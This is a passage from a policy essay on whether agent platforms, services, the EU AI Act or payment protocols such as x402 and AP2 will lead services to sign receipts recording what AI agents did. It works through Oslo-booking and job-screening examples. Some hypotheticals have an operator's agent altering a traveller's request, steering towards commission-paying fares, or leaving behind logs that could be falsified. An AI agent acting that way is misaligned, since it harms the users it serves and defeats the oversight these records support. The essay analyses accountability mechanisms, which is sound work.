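Still, Anthropic has the means to enforce a technical rule. It attributes 30% of rejections to missing labels on tools, and developers have to add the labels before their connectors can appear in the directory. It also requires connectors already in the directory to comply with future policy changes, so it could introduce a rule on receipts without renegotiating thousands of contracts. But a label takes one line of code, while receipts require keys, a log and people to maintain them, so developers' willingness to add labels is weak evidence that they would accept receipts.

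The directory's reviews would also have to be stricter. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. Reviewers test every tool only for connectors that move up to the "Verified" label, and Anthropic cautions that even this label "isn't a security audit". Receipts might be easier to check than most other things, because Anthropic's telemetry already covers all the inputs and outputs of a connector's tools. The company could compare hashes of that data with the hashes in the receipts and flag any service whose receipts were missing or wrong.

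Under the directory's present rules, Anthropic would find it hard to reward signing instead of requiring it. Listings are free, so there is no fee to reduce, and Anthropic promises not to favour one connector over another, so it could hardly move services that sign to the top of the list. It could add a label for them, as it has for verification.

OpenAI runs a similar directory for ChatGPT. It reviews submissions before listing them, and its *Plugin guidelines* apply to every plugin in the directory. Developers submit connection details, testing guidelines, a directory description and a choice of countries, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. Alpic, which sells tools to these developers, says in *How to submit your app to the ChatGPT Directory* that reviewers check that labels match what the tools do, that the app declares the exact domains it loads data from,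 and that replies contain only what the request needs, without internal identifiers, logs or debugging data.

Neither OpenAI's list nor Alpic's includes a signed receipt. The rule about replies could even discourage receipts, since a reviewer might treat the signed data as clutter. Sello would avoid this problem because the service sends its receipts to a log instead of attaching them to the reply.

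A directory controls only part of what agents do. Users can connect Claude to unlisted services, and an agent with a web browser can visit an airline's ordinary website. Some listed connectors also belong to intermediaries. If a travel company's connector passes a booking on to the airline, the travel company's receipt shows what it received from the agent, but the traveller has nothing signed by the airline.

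The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that these connectors use, have wide influence but little power to exclude anyone. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, report over 110 million downloads a month for MCP software. The maintainers could make signing easier by defining a standard format for receipts, which would save every platform from inventing its own. Existing receipt formats, including Sello, are so far separate proposals. However, anyone can build a connector from a published specification, and the maintainers don't control access to users, so they can't withhold it from a service that ignores part of the specification. A directory or other gatekeeper would have to require signing.

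Large cloud companies might have more power, because they host businesses' agents. Dey and Viradecha name Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform as examples. They describe the governance controls built into current agent clouds as minimal, although their detailed tests covered a smaller platform, Agentverse. A cloud company could in principle block its customers' agents from calling services that don't sign. It would be harder to get paying customers to accept this than a rule about what appears in a directory, because it would interfere with their own software.

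None of these companies is known to require signed receipts from outside services. Sello's lack of adopters in mid-2026 also suggests that no large platform does, since such a requirement would probably have led at least a few services to adopt one format or another.

### When the gatekeeper is also the operator

The main objection to relying on agent platforms, and a serious one, is that they would be gathering evidence about themselves, whereas browser makers who set rules for certificate authorities mostly regulate other companies. If ChatGPT books the flight to Oslo, OpenAI is the operator, and the traveller could use the airline's receipt to show that OpenAI's software had changed the request.

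Chan and colleagues describe a related conflict in their 2025 paper. They doubt that AI companies would offer as many tools for reviewing and blocking an agent's actions as users need. A company might not want people to limit activities that earn it money, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements. They compare this with social media companies, which have not given users fine control over sensational content even though such control would improve the product. Receipts would threaten the same income if they showed, for example, that an agent kept choosing fares that paid its operator a commission.

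With 95% signing, the invented platform gained $2.7 million a year from refusing the rest. If receipts also led to $4 million a year in claims against it, it would instead lose $1.3 million a year and be better off not requiring signing.

A platform that usually behaves well might see a benefit in requiring signed receipts. When a booking goes wrong, the traveller is likely to blame the agent first, and the platform's own log will not convince anyone who suspects the platform. A receipt signed by the airline could clear the platform. Because the platform already records what its agents send and receive, it would use receipts almost entirely to persuade others. How useful that would be depends on how often customers wrongly accuse the platform, which nobody outside the company knows.

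Business customers could also push platforms towards receipts. A large company that uses another firm's agents to order supplies is the owner in those transactions and, unlike a traveller, can demand evidence in its contract. If a cloud company only hosts an agent that a customer built, the customer is the operator, and the cloud company has less to fear from what the receipts reveal.

Even if a platform adopted a rule, it might choose a version that protected itself. It could ask services to send it the receipts, then withhold the embarrassing ones. With Sello, a platform that issued the agents' tokens could put its own encryption key in them. A useful rule would therefore have to specify who receives the receipts and who issues the tokens, and someone other than the platform would have to check compliance.

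A platform could also use receipts to keep out competitors. Chan and colleagues warn that a dominant company may benefit from systems that don't work with anyone else's, and give the example of a restaurant that cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. An airline that had to produce different receipts for each platform would have to pay to develop each version, and might sign only for the largest platform. They also warn that a poor standard can be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Internet providers still announce routes to one another through a protocol that does not verify them, although a Pakistani provider's mistaken announcement took YouTube offline around the world in 2008.

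Outside reports could partly make up for the platforms' conflict of interest. Chan and colleagues propose that people, companies and other agents report harmful incidents involving the agents they deal with. An agent's deployer may never see the effects of a malicious message that its agent sent to someone else's, and no platform monitors an agent that someone runs on their own computer. In such cases, the other party to the call may be the only one able to report what happened. Chan and colleagues identify false reports as a problem. Signed receipts could help, because whoever received a report could check that the call took place. Companies may still hesitate to report incidents that make them look bad, and Chan and colleagues expect accountability to require some government involvement.

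### When services demand signatures from agents

Services also control access, and they can require agents to sign their requests without waiting for agent platforms to demand signed receipts. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, provides a way to do this. An agent's operator publishes a public key on its own website and uses the matching secret key to sign the requests its agents send. The service looks up the public key, checks the signature, and decides whether to let the agent in.

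*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) anticipated this arrangement, suggesting that services could provide distributed enforcement by turning away agents that did not identify themselves. A bank, for instance, might accept only agents with identifiers from operators it trusts. The paper also proposed that services keep logs of agents' activity, and argued that many would do so willingly because logs help them improve their products and prevent abuse. However, the services would hold those logs themselves, so the logs would not protect the owner as a receipt would.

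Signed requests are much more likely to be adopted than signed receipts, because the party that demands them also benefits from them. A website that checks signatures can block an abusive operator, limit how often an agent calls, and admit agents that it would otherwise mistake for malicious bots. It can start without waiting for other websites. The operator has to do the signing, but in return it gets the access its product needs. Even so, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* showed that adoption began slowly.

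Services would also find it difficult to refuse unsigned agents. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that an agent can avoid a service's API and use its website as a person would. A service that rejected every unsigned visit would therefore reject its human customers. The 2025 paper develops the idea of offering agents a separate entrance with faster responses and higher limits. A service could do this and leave its ordinary website slower for anything that behaves like software. The paper warns that agents are getting better at using websites designed for people, so such an offer may be attractive only for a limited time.

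For the Oslo booking, a signed request would mainly protect the airline. If the operator's software had asked for a non-refundable fare, the airline could produce the signed request and the operator could not deny sending it. This works only if the signature covers the contents of the request. Early drafts of Web Bot Auth required it to cover only the site being contacted and an expiry time, so a signature that met just that requirement would show who sent the request but not which fare they wanted.

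If the airline was at fault, the signed request would help the traveller much less. The airline could withhold its copy. The operator could produce its own, but this would prove only that the operator had written and signed the request at some point, not what the airline received or sent back. An airline therefore has good reason to demand signatures from agents, but that reason does not extend to providing its own.

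The two kinds of signature could still support each other. A service that checks signed requests already knows which operator is calling, so it could name the operator in its receipts and remove some of the doubt about who acted. It also has software for handling keys and signatures, which should make receipts easier to add. And an operator that has to sign its requests to get access could ask for a signed reply in return. But the operators with enough customers to insist on this are mostly the large platforms, which have their own reasons not to ask.

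Requiring agents to sign could also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that if useful services accepted agents only from certified operators, people would feel pressure to use those operators even if they collected too much data or served some users badly, such as speakers of less common languages. The researchers suggest limiting the requirement to high-risk services and supporting free, open-source tools so that people who run their own agents can also get identifiers. Their model is Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates automatically.

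## The view that the law should require signed records

A website that makes agents sign their requests is protecting itself, and a platform that made services sign would mostly be protecting its customers and its reputation. Someone outside the transaction can't impose such a requirement. Suppose an employer's agent screens a job applicant by querying a background-check company. The company sends information about another person with the same name, and the agent rejects the applicant. A signed receipt would help to establish what the agent asked and what the company answered, but the applicant chose neither of them and so had no chance to insist on one.

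*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined. The people affected were rarely notified, and rarely had a way to identify the agent's action from outside or to challenge it. According to the paper, the person who needs a remedy is often not the person who gave the agent permission.

The argument for a legal duty is that nobody who could pay for receipts has much reason to consider these people's interests. Suppose, using invented figures, that receipts would cost the background-check company $300,000 a year. The company would save $50,000 on disputes, and employers would pay $100,000 more for checks that came with receipts. The 200,000 people checked each year would gain an average of $2 each, or $400,000, mostly because a few of them could overturn a wrong decision. Receipts would be worth $550,000 in total, but the company would gain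 only $150,000, so it would not issue them. Applicants could not easily make up the difference, since collecting $2 from each of them would probably cost more than $2.

A law could also reach companies that would rather lose a platform's business than sign. The careless airline in the earlier example expected receipts to cost it $2 million a year in claims, and it would sign only if refusing cost it more than $2.25 million a year. If inspectors caught one offender in ten each year, the fine would have to exceed $22.5 million. With small fines or few inspections, the law would therefore miss the companies that owners most need it to reach. The United States has already tried a broadly similar law for telephone calls.

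### What the EU AI Act requires

Figuera's hopes for a mandate rest on the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system professionally. Either may be the agent's operator. For example, if a software company runs a recruitment agent for employers, the company is the provider and operator, and the employer is the deployer and owner.

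| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | Make the system able to record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the purposes of the logs but few of their contents. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where the logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not specify whether a recruitment agent must record the name it sent to a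 background-check company.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the six-month minimum for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the one for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change either period. An applicant who learned of the mistake after seven months might find that nobody still had the log. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, so the applicant should know that the employer used one. But none of the three articles entitles the applicant to a copy of the log, and none requires a signature or a record kept by anyone outside the company.

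Most of the Act's high-risk uses are in Annex III, which covers areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts (Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*). Annex I covers AI in regulated products. The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent's classification depends on its use. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent that ranks job candidates or assesses creditworthiness is high-risk. An agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds is normally not high-risk.

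Booking flights is not on the list either, but a general-purpose agent that also books flights might still count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude them. If the final version keeps that position, many popular agents may need logs that meet Article 12. However, the guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

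The traveller in the Oslo example would have no logging duties in any case, because the amended Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exemption does not cover the company that provides the agent.

As of December 2026, none of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. The Union said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The original date for Annex III was 2 August 2026.

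Even then, under amendments the European Union adopted, systems already on the market will be exempt until their designs change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies often replace the model behind an agent, so an agent's exemption may depend on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

### Whether the Act reaches a service that an agent calls

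According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act recognises three main roles in the supply of AI: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system, and the deployer. A background-check company does not take on any of these roles just because an agent queries its database. If it scores applicants with its own AI, it may have duties for that system, but it would keep that system's logs itself and would not have to sign them.

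Article 25(4) comes closest to covering such a company. It applies to third parties that supply "tools, services, components, or processes" for use in a high-risk system. The system's provider and the supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE, a Brussels research centre, interprets this as extending the Act's rules on cooperation to suppliers as well as the companies that build and use AI, in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026).

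The article's scope is unclear. A background-check company with a contract to serve a recruitment agent probably supplies a service for use in that system. A university whose public website the same agent visits to confirm a degree probably does not, since it may not know the agent exists. The many services with public APIs and standard terms fall between these two cases, and an agent may choose them for itself while it is running. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 that could clarify these cases.

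Even a broad reading of the article would not require suppliers to issue signed receipts. The supplier would owe information to the provider, not to the owner or the applicant, and only as much as the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act does not require signed logs, so the provider does not need signed receipts to comply. The article also ties the supplier's help to "the generally acknowledged state of the art", and signed receipts hardly fit that description because no service has adopted them.

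The Omnibus added fines for breaches of Article 25(4), but describes the obligations as those of "providers and operators". The Act defines "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, so it is doubtful whether a regulator could fine an ordinary database company that supplies no AI. The Omnibus also exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools and services from the article.

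This weakens Figuera's expectation that adoption would follow if the Commission specified a receipt format. A format for Article 12 logs would bind the providers of high-risk systems, but services would have no duty to use it. Providers could still ask for receipts in their Article 25(4) agreements. To get signed records from services, legislators would have to create a new duty, either for the services or for the companies whose agents call them.

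### What the standards drafts ask for

Technical standards could add detail that the Act lacks, because a company that follows an approved European standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. Zhao reviewed the main American and internet drafts as they stood in September 2026.

| Draft | Subject | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 300-1 (July 2026) | Public documentation of AI | Descriptions of datasets and models, leaving whole systems to future work |
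| NIST AI 200-2 (August 2026) | Evaluation of AI systems | A framework for testing, with a warning that benchmarks often measure proxies |
| IETF draft on agent identity, AIMS (September 2026) | Identity and authorization of agents | Audit records that show tampering, with seven minimum fields |

The two NIST drafts cover how to describe and test AI, so they are of little help in finding out what a particular agent did. AIMS, a working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is more relevant. It is meant to let people reconstruct an agent's behaviour and permissions afterwards. It also distinguishes a click on "confirm" in the agent's own interface from an authorization that a separate server has issued and recorded. But it binds only those who choose to implement it. A hash chain would probably meet its requirement for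 evidence of tampering, but the chain that Dai and colleagues tested accepted every falsified log as valid.

Two standards are directly relevant to the EU's logging rules. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, had reached its final draft by the end of August 2026, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval a month later. Their texts are not public, so the public can't check whether they mention records by outside services. The Future Society, a nonprofit, concluded in a report cited by Nannini and colleagues that the European standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

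Zhao mainly criticizes Article 12 for requiring logs without identifying which records, or which writers, could settle a particular claim. For example, Zhao's proof about the two histories showed that confirming the logs are complete requires a record the agent does not write. Auditors deal with a similar problem in company accounts by starting from outside evidence, such as a supplier's confirmation, and checking for a matching entry in the company's books.

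Zhao therefore proposes that standards require a "named second writer" for each class of consequential action, whose records someone would regularly compare with the agent's log in both directions. An entry only in the agent's log may describe something that never happened, and an entry only in the second writer's records may be an action the agent left out. In one of Zhao's invented cases, a server records a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway records its delivery four seconds later. Both match the agent's log, so an auditor can conclude that this email followed the rules. In another, a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour, and Zhao would call the result undecidable rather than assume that nobody approved the email.

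This argument supports a second record, but not necessarily one that an outside service signs. The gateway and the approval server in Zhao's example belong to the same firm as the agent, though other staff run them. Their records are enough if the suspect is the agent or the team responsible for it. They would not reassure a job applicant who suspected the whole company, and the background-check company would then be a much better second writer. A law could start by requiring a second writer for high-risk systems, and require an outside one only where the operator's interests conflict with those of the people affected. Zhao has not tested the method on real systems, and a second record still misses any action that can bypass it.

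### Letting a regulator read the receipts

Encrypting receipts to the owner is a problem for the applicant, because the owner is the employer, who could read the evidence and keep quiet about it. Figuera suggests that services could encrypt each receipt to a regulator as well. The service would encrypt the receipt with a new key, then encrypt that key twice, once for the owner and once for the regulator. The regulator's public key would come from an official registry for the jurisdiction. During an audit, the regulator could open the receipts without the owner's help. Sello does not yet include this feature.

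Under the EU AI Act, providers must give authorities access to their logs on request, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*. The company therefore knows that someone is looking and roughly what the regulator wants. A regulator with a key to a public log could instead download every receipt encrypted to that key and read them all without the owners knowing.

Figuera does not discuss what a government might do with such a key. If the regulator could connect the tokens to a person, the receipts would show that the person's agent had contacted a clinic, a divorce lawyer and a trade union in the same week, even without the text of the requests. The large service in the earlier example would add about 31.5 billion receipts a year to those that one key could open. A thief who copied the key could read them too, and a later government could give the key to the police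 or the tax authorities.

Some of these risks have technical remedies. The regulator could change its key every month, so that a stolen key would expose only a month of receipts. It could also split the key with a court, so that neither could open the receipts alone. Legislators could limit the arrangement to companies' high-risk systems and leave out personal agents.

A regulator might not need a key, because Sello leaves the hash of the agent's token readable. An employer could register the hashes of its agents' tokens with the regulator, which would count the matching receipts in the log and order the employer to unlock them. An employer that unlocked 38 receipts out of 40 would have to explain the other two. The scheme would fail if the employer used an unregistered token or claimed to have lost its private key, so the law would need penalties for both. But the regulator would have to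 name a target and ask it to unlock its receipts, which makes mass surveillance much harder.

### Foreign companies and small ones

An EU law cannot easily bind a background-check company in Texas. The AI Act can apply to providers and deployers outside Europe if people use their system's output in the EU, as AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains, but a service that only answers an agent's calls is neither a provider nor a deployer. The best reply is to put the duty on the company using the agent. The law could require European employers to choose services that sign their records whenever a recruitment agent checks an applicant's background. The Texan company would then have to sign or lose its European customers, just as it would if a large platform had made the rule. This would work less well for services that do little business in Europe, and it would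 not help a traveller who books through a foreign agent for personal use.

A direct duty on services would fall hardest on small ones. For the hotel site in the earlier example, signing would cost $17,000 a year and bring in $1,000, a net loss of $16,000. The site would lose only $8,000 by turning agents away, so a law that applied only to agents' calls would lead it to ban agents. If a hosted signing service cut the total cost of signing to $7,000, its net loss would be $6,000 and the site would sign.

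Legislators could exempt small companies instead. The Omnibus already gives them simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. However, operators could then avoid signed records by using exempt services, just as they could if signing were optional. Requiring signatures only for certain types of action would leave less room for this. The law would then cover a small company that runs background checks but exempt weather services of any size.

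A service can meet such a duty only if it knows that an agent is calling, so legislators would also have to require agents to identify themselves, at least for actions that need receipts.

### Deletion and unfinished standards

Permanent public logs are hard to reconcile with European data protection law, which limits how long companies may keep personal data and often gives people a right to have it deleted. Encryption helps, but Sello's receipts may still count as personal data for anyone who can open them or link their tokens to a person.

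A law could avoid most of this problem by requiring services to sign receipts and deliver them to the owner without publishing them. The owner could then delete them. Once a day, the service could publish a single hash covering all its receipts, which would establish their dates without revealing who had used the service. The owner could no longer search a public log for receipts that never arrived, so the service would have to deliver them without going through the operator. Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed to settle the claim, with limits on access and retention.

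The objection I would expect engineers to press hardest is that nobody knows yet which design works.

Figuera compared Sello with seven other systems for recording agents' actions and found none in which the called service alone held the signing key in the way Sello requires. Nguyen and Husain (2026) reviewed a wider set of proposals for agents' identities, permissions and records in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, and found that most covered only part of the problem. Their own design raised the share of attacks contained from 43% to 84%, but this was in a simulation of eight organisations that ran as a single program. A law that required one of these formats now could leave companies with a poor one for decades.

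Legislators could instead specify the result and leave the format open. For example, the law could require that someone other than the operator write the record, that the owner receive it directly, and that an outsider be able to check it. The AI Act took much the same approach to logging, and the EU delayed the Act's high-risk rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, partly because the standards were late. A new requirement would therefore need a working standard before its deadline. It would probably also need a trial in one field, such as background checks for employers, where contracts already connect the agent's provider to the service.

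## The view that payment and customers will reward signing

Working formats for signed records already exist in payments, though no legislature asked for them. Since 2025, companies that want agents to shop have been writing rules for how agents pay, and some of those rules include a signature from the seller.

On the commercial view, signing will spread much as card payment did. Shops put up with card fees and security checks because customers want to pay by card. A service might likewise sign because a signature gets it paid, helps it win disputes or brings in buyers. If those gains exceed the cost, nobody has to force the service to sign, and rule-makers don't have to decide in advance which calls should get a receipt.

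### Settlement coupling and the trust premium

Figuera sketches two commercial paths. In one, settlement coupling, a payment system would pay services that issue receipts and withhold payment from those that don't. Figuera calls this more a problem of market design than of protocol design, and the hard part is finding someone to withhold the money. In the earlier adoption model, the payment company would be the gatekeeper. It may be better placed for this than an agent platform, because an airline needs payment more than it needs one platform's customers. A card network also usually doesn't run the agent, so receipts would seldom be evidence against it.

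The other path is a trust premium, meaning that services with receipts could charge more in marketplaces where agents do the buying. Figuera expects a slow start, because owners would first have to learn why receipts are worth paying for. Agents might speed this up, because they could check for valid signatures almost instantly and rank the results accordingly, while few people comparing flights would look into an airline's record-keeping. Honest airlines would probably sign first, since receipts rarely hurt them. Buyers would then have some reason to suspect the rest, and the better airlines among them would sign to avoid suspicion. Economists call this process unravelling. It stalls if buyers don't notice who has signed, and when agents do the buying, their operators decide whether they check.

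The size of the premium depends heavily on the price of what the agent buys. Suppose, with invented figures, that one purchase in 500 goes wrong and costs the buyer the full price, and that a receipt raises the chance of a refund from 50% to 80%. The receipt is then worth 0.06% of the price. The small hotel site in the earlier example would spend $15,000 a year on signing. Even if buyers paid the full value of each receipt, the site would need this many sales to recover the cost:

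| Price of each purchase | Value of the receipt | Sales needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0.30 | 50,000 |
| $50 | $0.03 | 500,000 |
| $0.05 | $0.00003 | 500 million |

A large airline could plausibly sell enough tickets to cover the cost of signing, but a company selling five-cent data lookups could not sell enough of them unless it already had most of what signing requires.

### What an x402 service signs

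Services that use x402 do have most of it. Coinbase introduced this protocol in May 2025 so that software could pay for online services in stablecoins, digital money pegged to the dollar. Over 87% of the payments are for less than ten cents, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

The agent requests something it wants to buy, and the service replies with its payment terms and code 402, which means "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorization to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the authorization to a blockchain, a public ledger of payments, and covers the transaction fee. The service then sends what the agent bought, with code 200 for success.

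x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension that adds two signatures. The service signs an offer with each 402 reply and a receipt with each 200 reply.

| Field | Offer (402) | Receipt (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Web address of the item requested | Yes | Yes |
| Blockchain used | Yes | Yes |
| Payment scheme, such as an exact price | Yes | No |
| Amount | Yes | No |
| Service's payment address | Yes | No |
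| Time the offer expires (five minutes by default) | Yes | No |
| Payer's wallet address | No | Yes |
| Time of issue | No | Yes |
| Identifier of the blockchain transaction | No | Only if the service turns it on |

The receipt leaves out the price, so the owner also needs the offer. The software that matches the two checks the web address, the blockchain, the payer's wallet and whether the receipt is recent, by default less than an hour old. If an agent bought two tickets through the same web address within an hour, at $420 and $515, either receipt would match either offer.

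If the receipt included the transaction identifier, anyone could look up the amount on the blockchain. x402 leaves the identifier out by default for privacy, but this protection is fairly weak. The receipt still shows the payer's wallet and the time, which a stranger could often use to find the payment on a public ledger.

The extension is easy to add, and signing costs little. A developer declares it in the settings for each paid address and supplies a signing key, without changing the code that provides the service. At the Google Cloud price of $0.03 per 10,000 signatures, signing one offer and one receipt in secure hardware costs $0.000006. That is 0.6% of a sale at a tenth of a cent, the price in x402's example. The share would be higher if many agents asked for prices without buying, or if the service accepted several forms of payment, because it signs a separate offer for each form.

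### What the x402 receipt leaves out

x402 presents receipts as proof of delivery. A receipt proves rather less, because it contains no hash of the request or the reply. If the traveller's agent paid for a refundable ticket and the airline sent back a non-refundable one, or an empty page, the receipt would look the same. A Sello receipt would at least let the traveller check which version of the request the airline had received.

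x402 also produces no receipt for a call that the service refuses, or for one where it takes the money and then fails to deliver. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) reports practical attacks, some of which leave a client that has paid without the service it paid for. The owner would then have the signed offer and the blockchain's record of the payment, which together are good evidence that money moved on stated terms. Neither contains the service's account of what happened next.

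The service returns the receipt to the client, which in practice means the agent or the operator's software. The operator cannot forge the receipt but can delete it, and the owner has no public log in which to find another copy. Receipts may also become harder to check over time. A service can show that a signing key belongs to it by listing the key in a file on its own website, but if it later removes the key, anyone checking an old receipt will not find the key there. x402 refers services that need something more permanent to outside identity and reputation companies.

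Because the setting applies to each web address separately, an airline could sign receipts for seat maps and leave them off for ticket sales.

A draft posted with the IETF, *x402 STARK Receipt Format Extension* (2026), would fix part of this. Anyone who wants to confirm the conditions of a payment now has to ask the facilitator, so the draft adds receipts that people can check offline. A receipt could also include an optional hash linking it to the work paid for, but unless the parties add more, the hash covers only the type of action, the agent's identifier, the scope and the time. The draft is an independent submission, and it makes facilitators responsible for the receipts, although they see the payment and may never see what the service sent.

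### How many payments, and how many receipts

No one has published a count of x402 services that sign receipts. A service sends receipts to its client in its replies, so researchers who study the blockchain cannot see them. These researchers can count payments, but the payments are also hard to interpret.

Grigera Naón reported figures from the analytics company Chainalysis showing that agents and other software had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, the blockchain where most of this activity takes place, by the third quarter of 2026. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. They grouped wallets by where their money came from and checked whether each payment went to anyone outside the payer's group.

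- In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop.
- In 64%, the payer and the recipient belonged to the same linked group. Some of these may be a legitimate platform's internal bookkeeping.
- The other 15% went outside any group the researchers could identify.

The researchers could show that only $187,861 reached a service they could name, though up to $20.3 million may have been genuine. The 25,163 paid resources on Base in Coinbase's catalogue led to only 811 recipients, and only 249 of them had ever earned $10 or more. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which used a shorter list of facilitators, found just 11.64 million payments on Base, worth $639,049.

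The headline figure therefore overstates the support for the commercial view. Only real customers might pay a premium for receipts, and there may not be many of them yet.

One of the main selling points x402's developers offer is that buyers can attach receipts to reviews, like the "Verified Purchase" label on a shopping site. But a service can pay itself from a wallet it controls and sign a valid receipt for the sale. In the same study, Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments could be reproduced for about $355,583 in transaction fees, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators pay those fees. If a marketplace rewarded services for their number of receipts, most of the rewards would go to services willing to pay themselves.

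### Who could withhold payment

Making payment depend on a signed receipt would be difficult in x402 because the service signs the receipt only after it has been paid. A facilitator could hold the money until it received a receipt, or stop working with services that failed to send one, but either rule would require changes to the protocol or to the facilitators' business. Facilitators do not currently need to see receipts.

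*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) attributes 71% of x402 payments across all blockchains to three facilitators as of May 2026. If those three required receipts, most sellers would have to comply or switch to another facilitator. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base alone, and anyone can start another. The foundation that has overseen x402 since July 2026 has 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. The members could make signing the default, which might do more than any premium because many developers never change defaults.

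### What merchants sign under other protocols

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, covers larger purchases, including those by card. Its current version is 0.2. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets online sign-in standards, announced that it would use AP2 to develop its own specifications for purchases by agents.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant must sign the checkout, the document that sets out the order, before the buyer approves it. The buyer then signs an authorization (AP2 calls it a "mandate") tied to that checkout by a hash, or the agent signs one within limits the buyer has already approved. After accepting or rejecting the authorization, the merchant must return a signed receipt. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the receipt gives the outcome, the merchant's name, the time, a hash of the authorization,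 and either an order number or an error code.

This would settle the Oslo dispute better than x402 would, and in one respect better than Sello. The sample checkout in AP2's documentation lists the items, the total price and the return policy, all under the merchant's signature. If an airline's checkout did the same, the traveller could read "non-refundable" in a document the airline could not disown. The traveller would also get a signed answer if the airline refused the purchase.

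AP2 also puts some evidence outside the operator's control. The company that processes the payment must send a signed receipt to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card or other payment method. The payment authorization contains a link to the checkout's hash, so the credential provider can confirm which order the payment was for, even if the operator has deleted all its own records. The credential provider may not have the text of the order, though, and AP2 leaves the rules for keeping and retrieving these records to later versions. The protocol also allows one company to take on several or all of the roles, so a company that ran the agent, supplied the card and sold the goods would hold every copy of the evidence.

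The Machine Payments Protocol, or MPP, comes from the payment company Stripe and Tempo Labs. Receipts are optional according to its documentation, which lists no signature among their fields. An operator could therefore alter a receipt, although someone with access to Stripe's records or the blockchain could use the receipt's payment reference to check the payment itself.

| Protocol | Does the service have to sign? | Is the record tied to what the agent bought? | Are refusals covered? | Who receives it? |
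|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402 with the extension | No, signing is optional | By web address only | No | The client |
| AP2 v0.2 | Yes, for every purchase | Yes, through the signed checkout | Yes, for rejected purchases | The shopping agent, with payment records also going to the credential provider |
| MPP | No, and the receipt has no signature field | By an identifier for the payment request | No | The client |
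| Sello | Yes | Yes, by hashes of the request and reply | Yes | The owner, through a public log |

AP2's requirement binds only companies that adopt it. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* ranks x402 far ahead of AP2 and MPP in traffic, so agents now mostly use the protocol with the weaker receipt. Merchants may also have to support several formats. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win.

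Card companies are concentrating on a different record, that of what a consumer authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a framework that would let merchants, banks and networks see this authorization, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). The framework would help a merchant defend itself when a customer denies approving a purchase, but it would do less for a customer who approved one thing and received another, unless the merchant also had to sign a record of what it sold.

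### How card companies moved the losses

Payment companies have previously got merchants to change their equipment without cutting anyone off. American banks generally used to bear the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. Chip cards are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes, but a shop that bought chip terminals would mostly have saved the banks money. On 1 October 2015, the main US card networks moved the loss to the shop's side of the transaction when someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop without a chip terminal.

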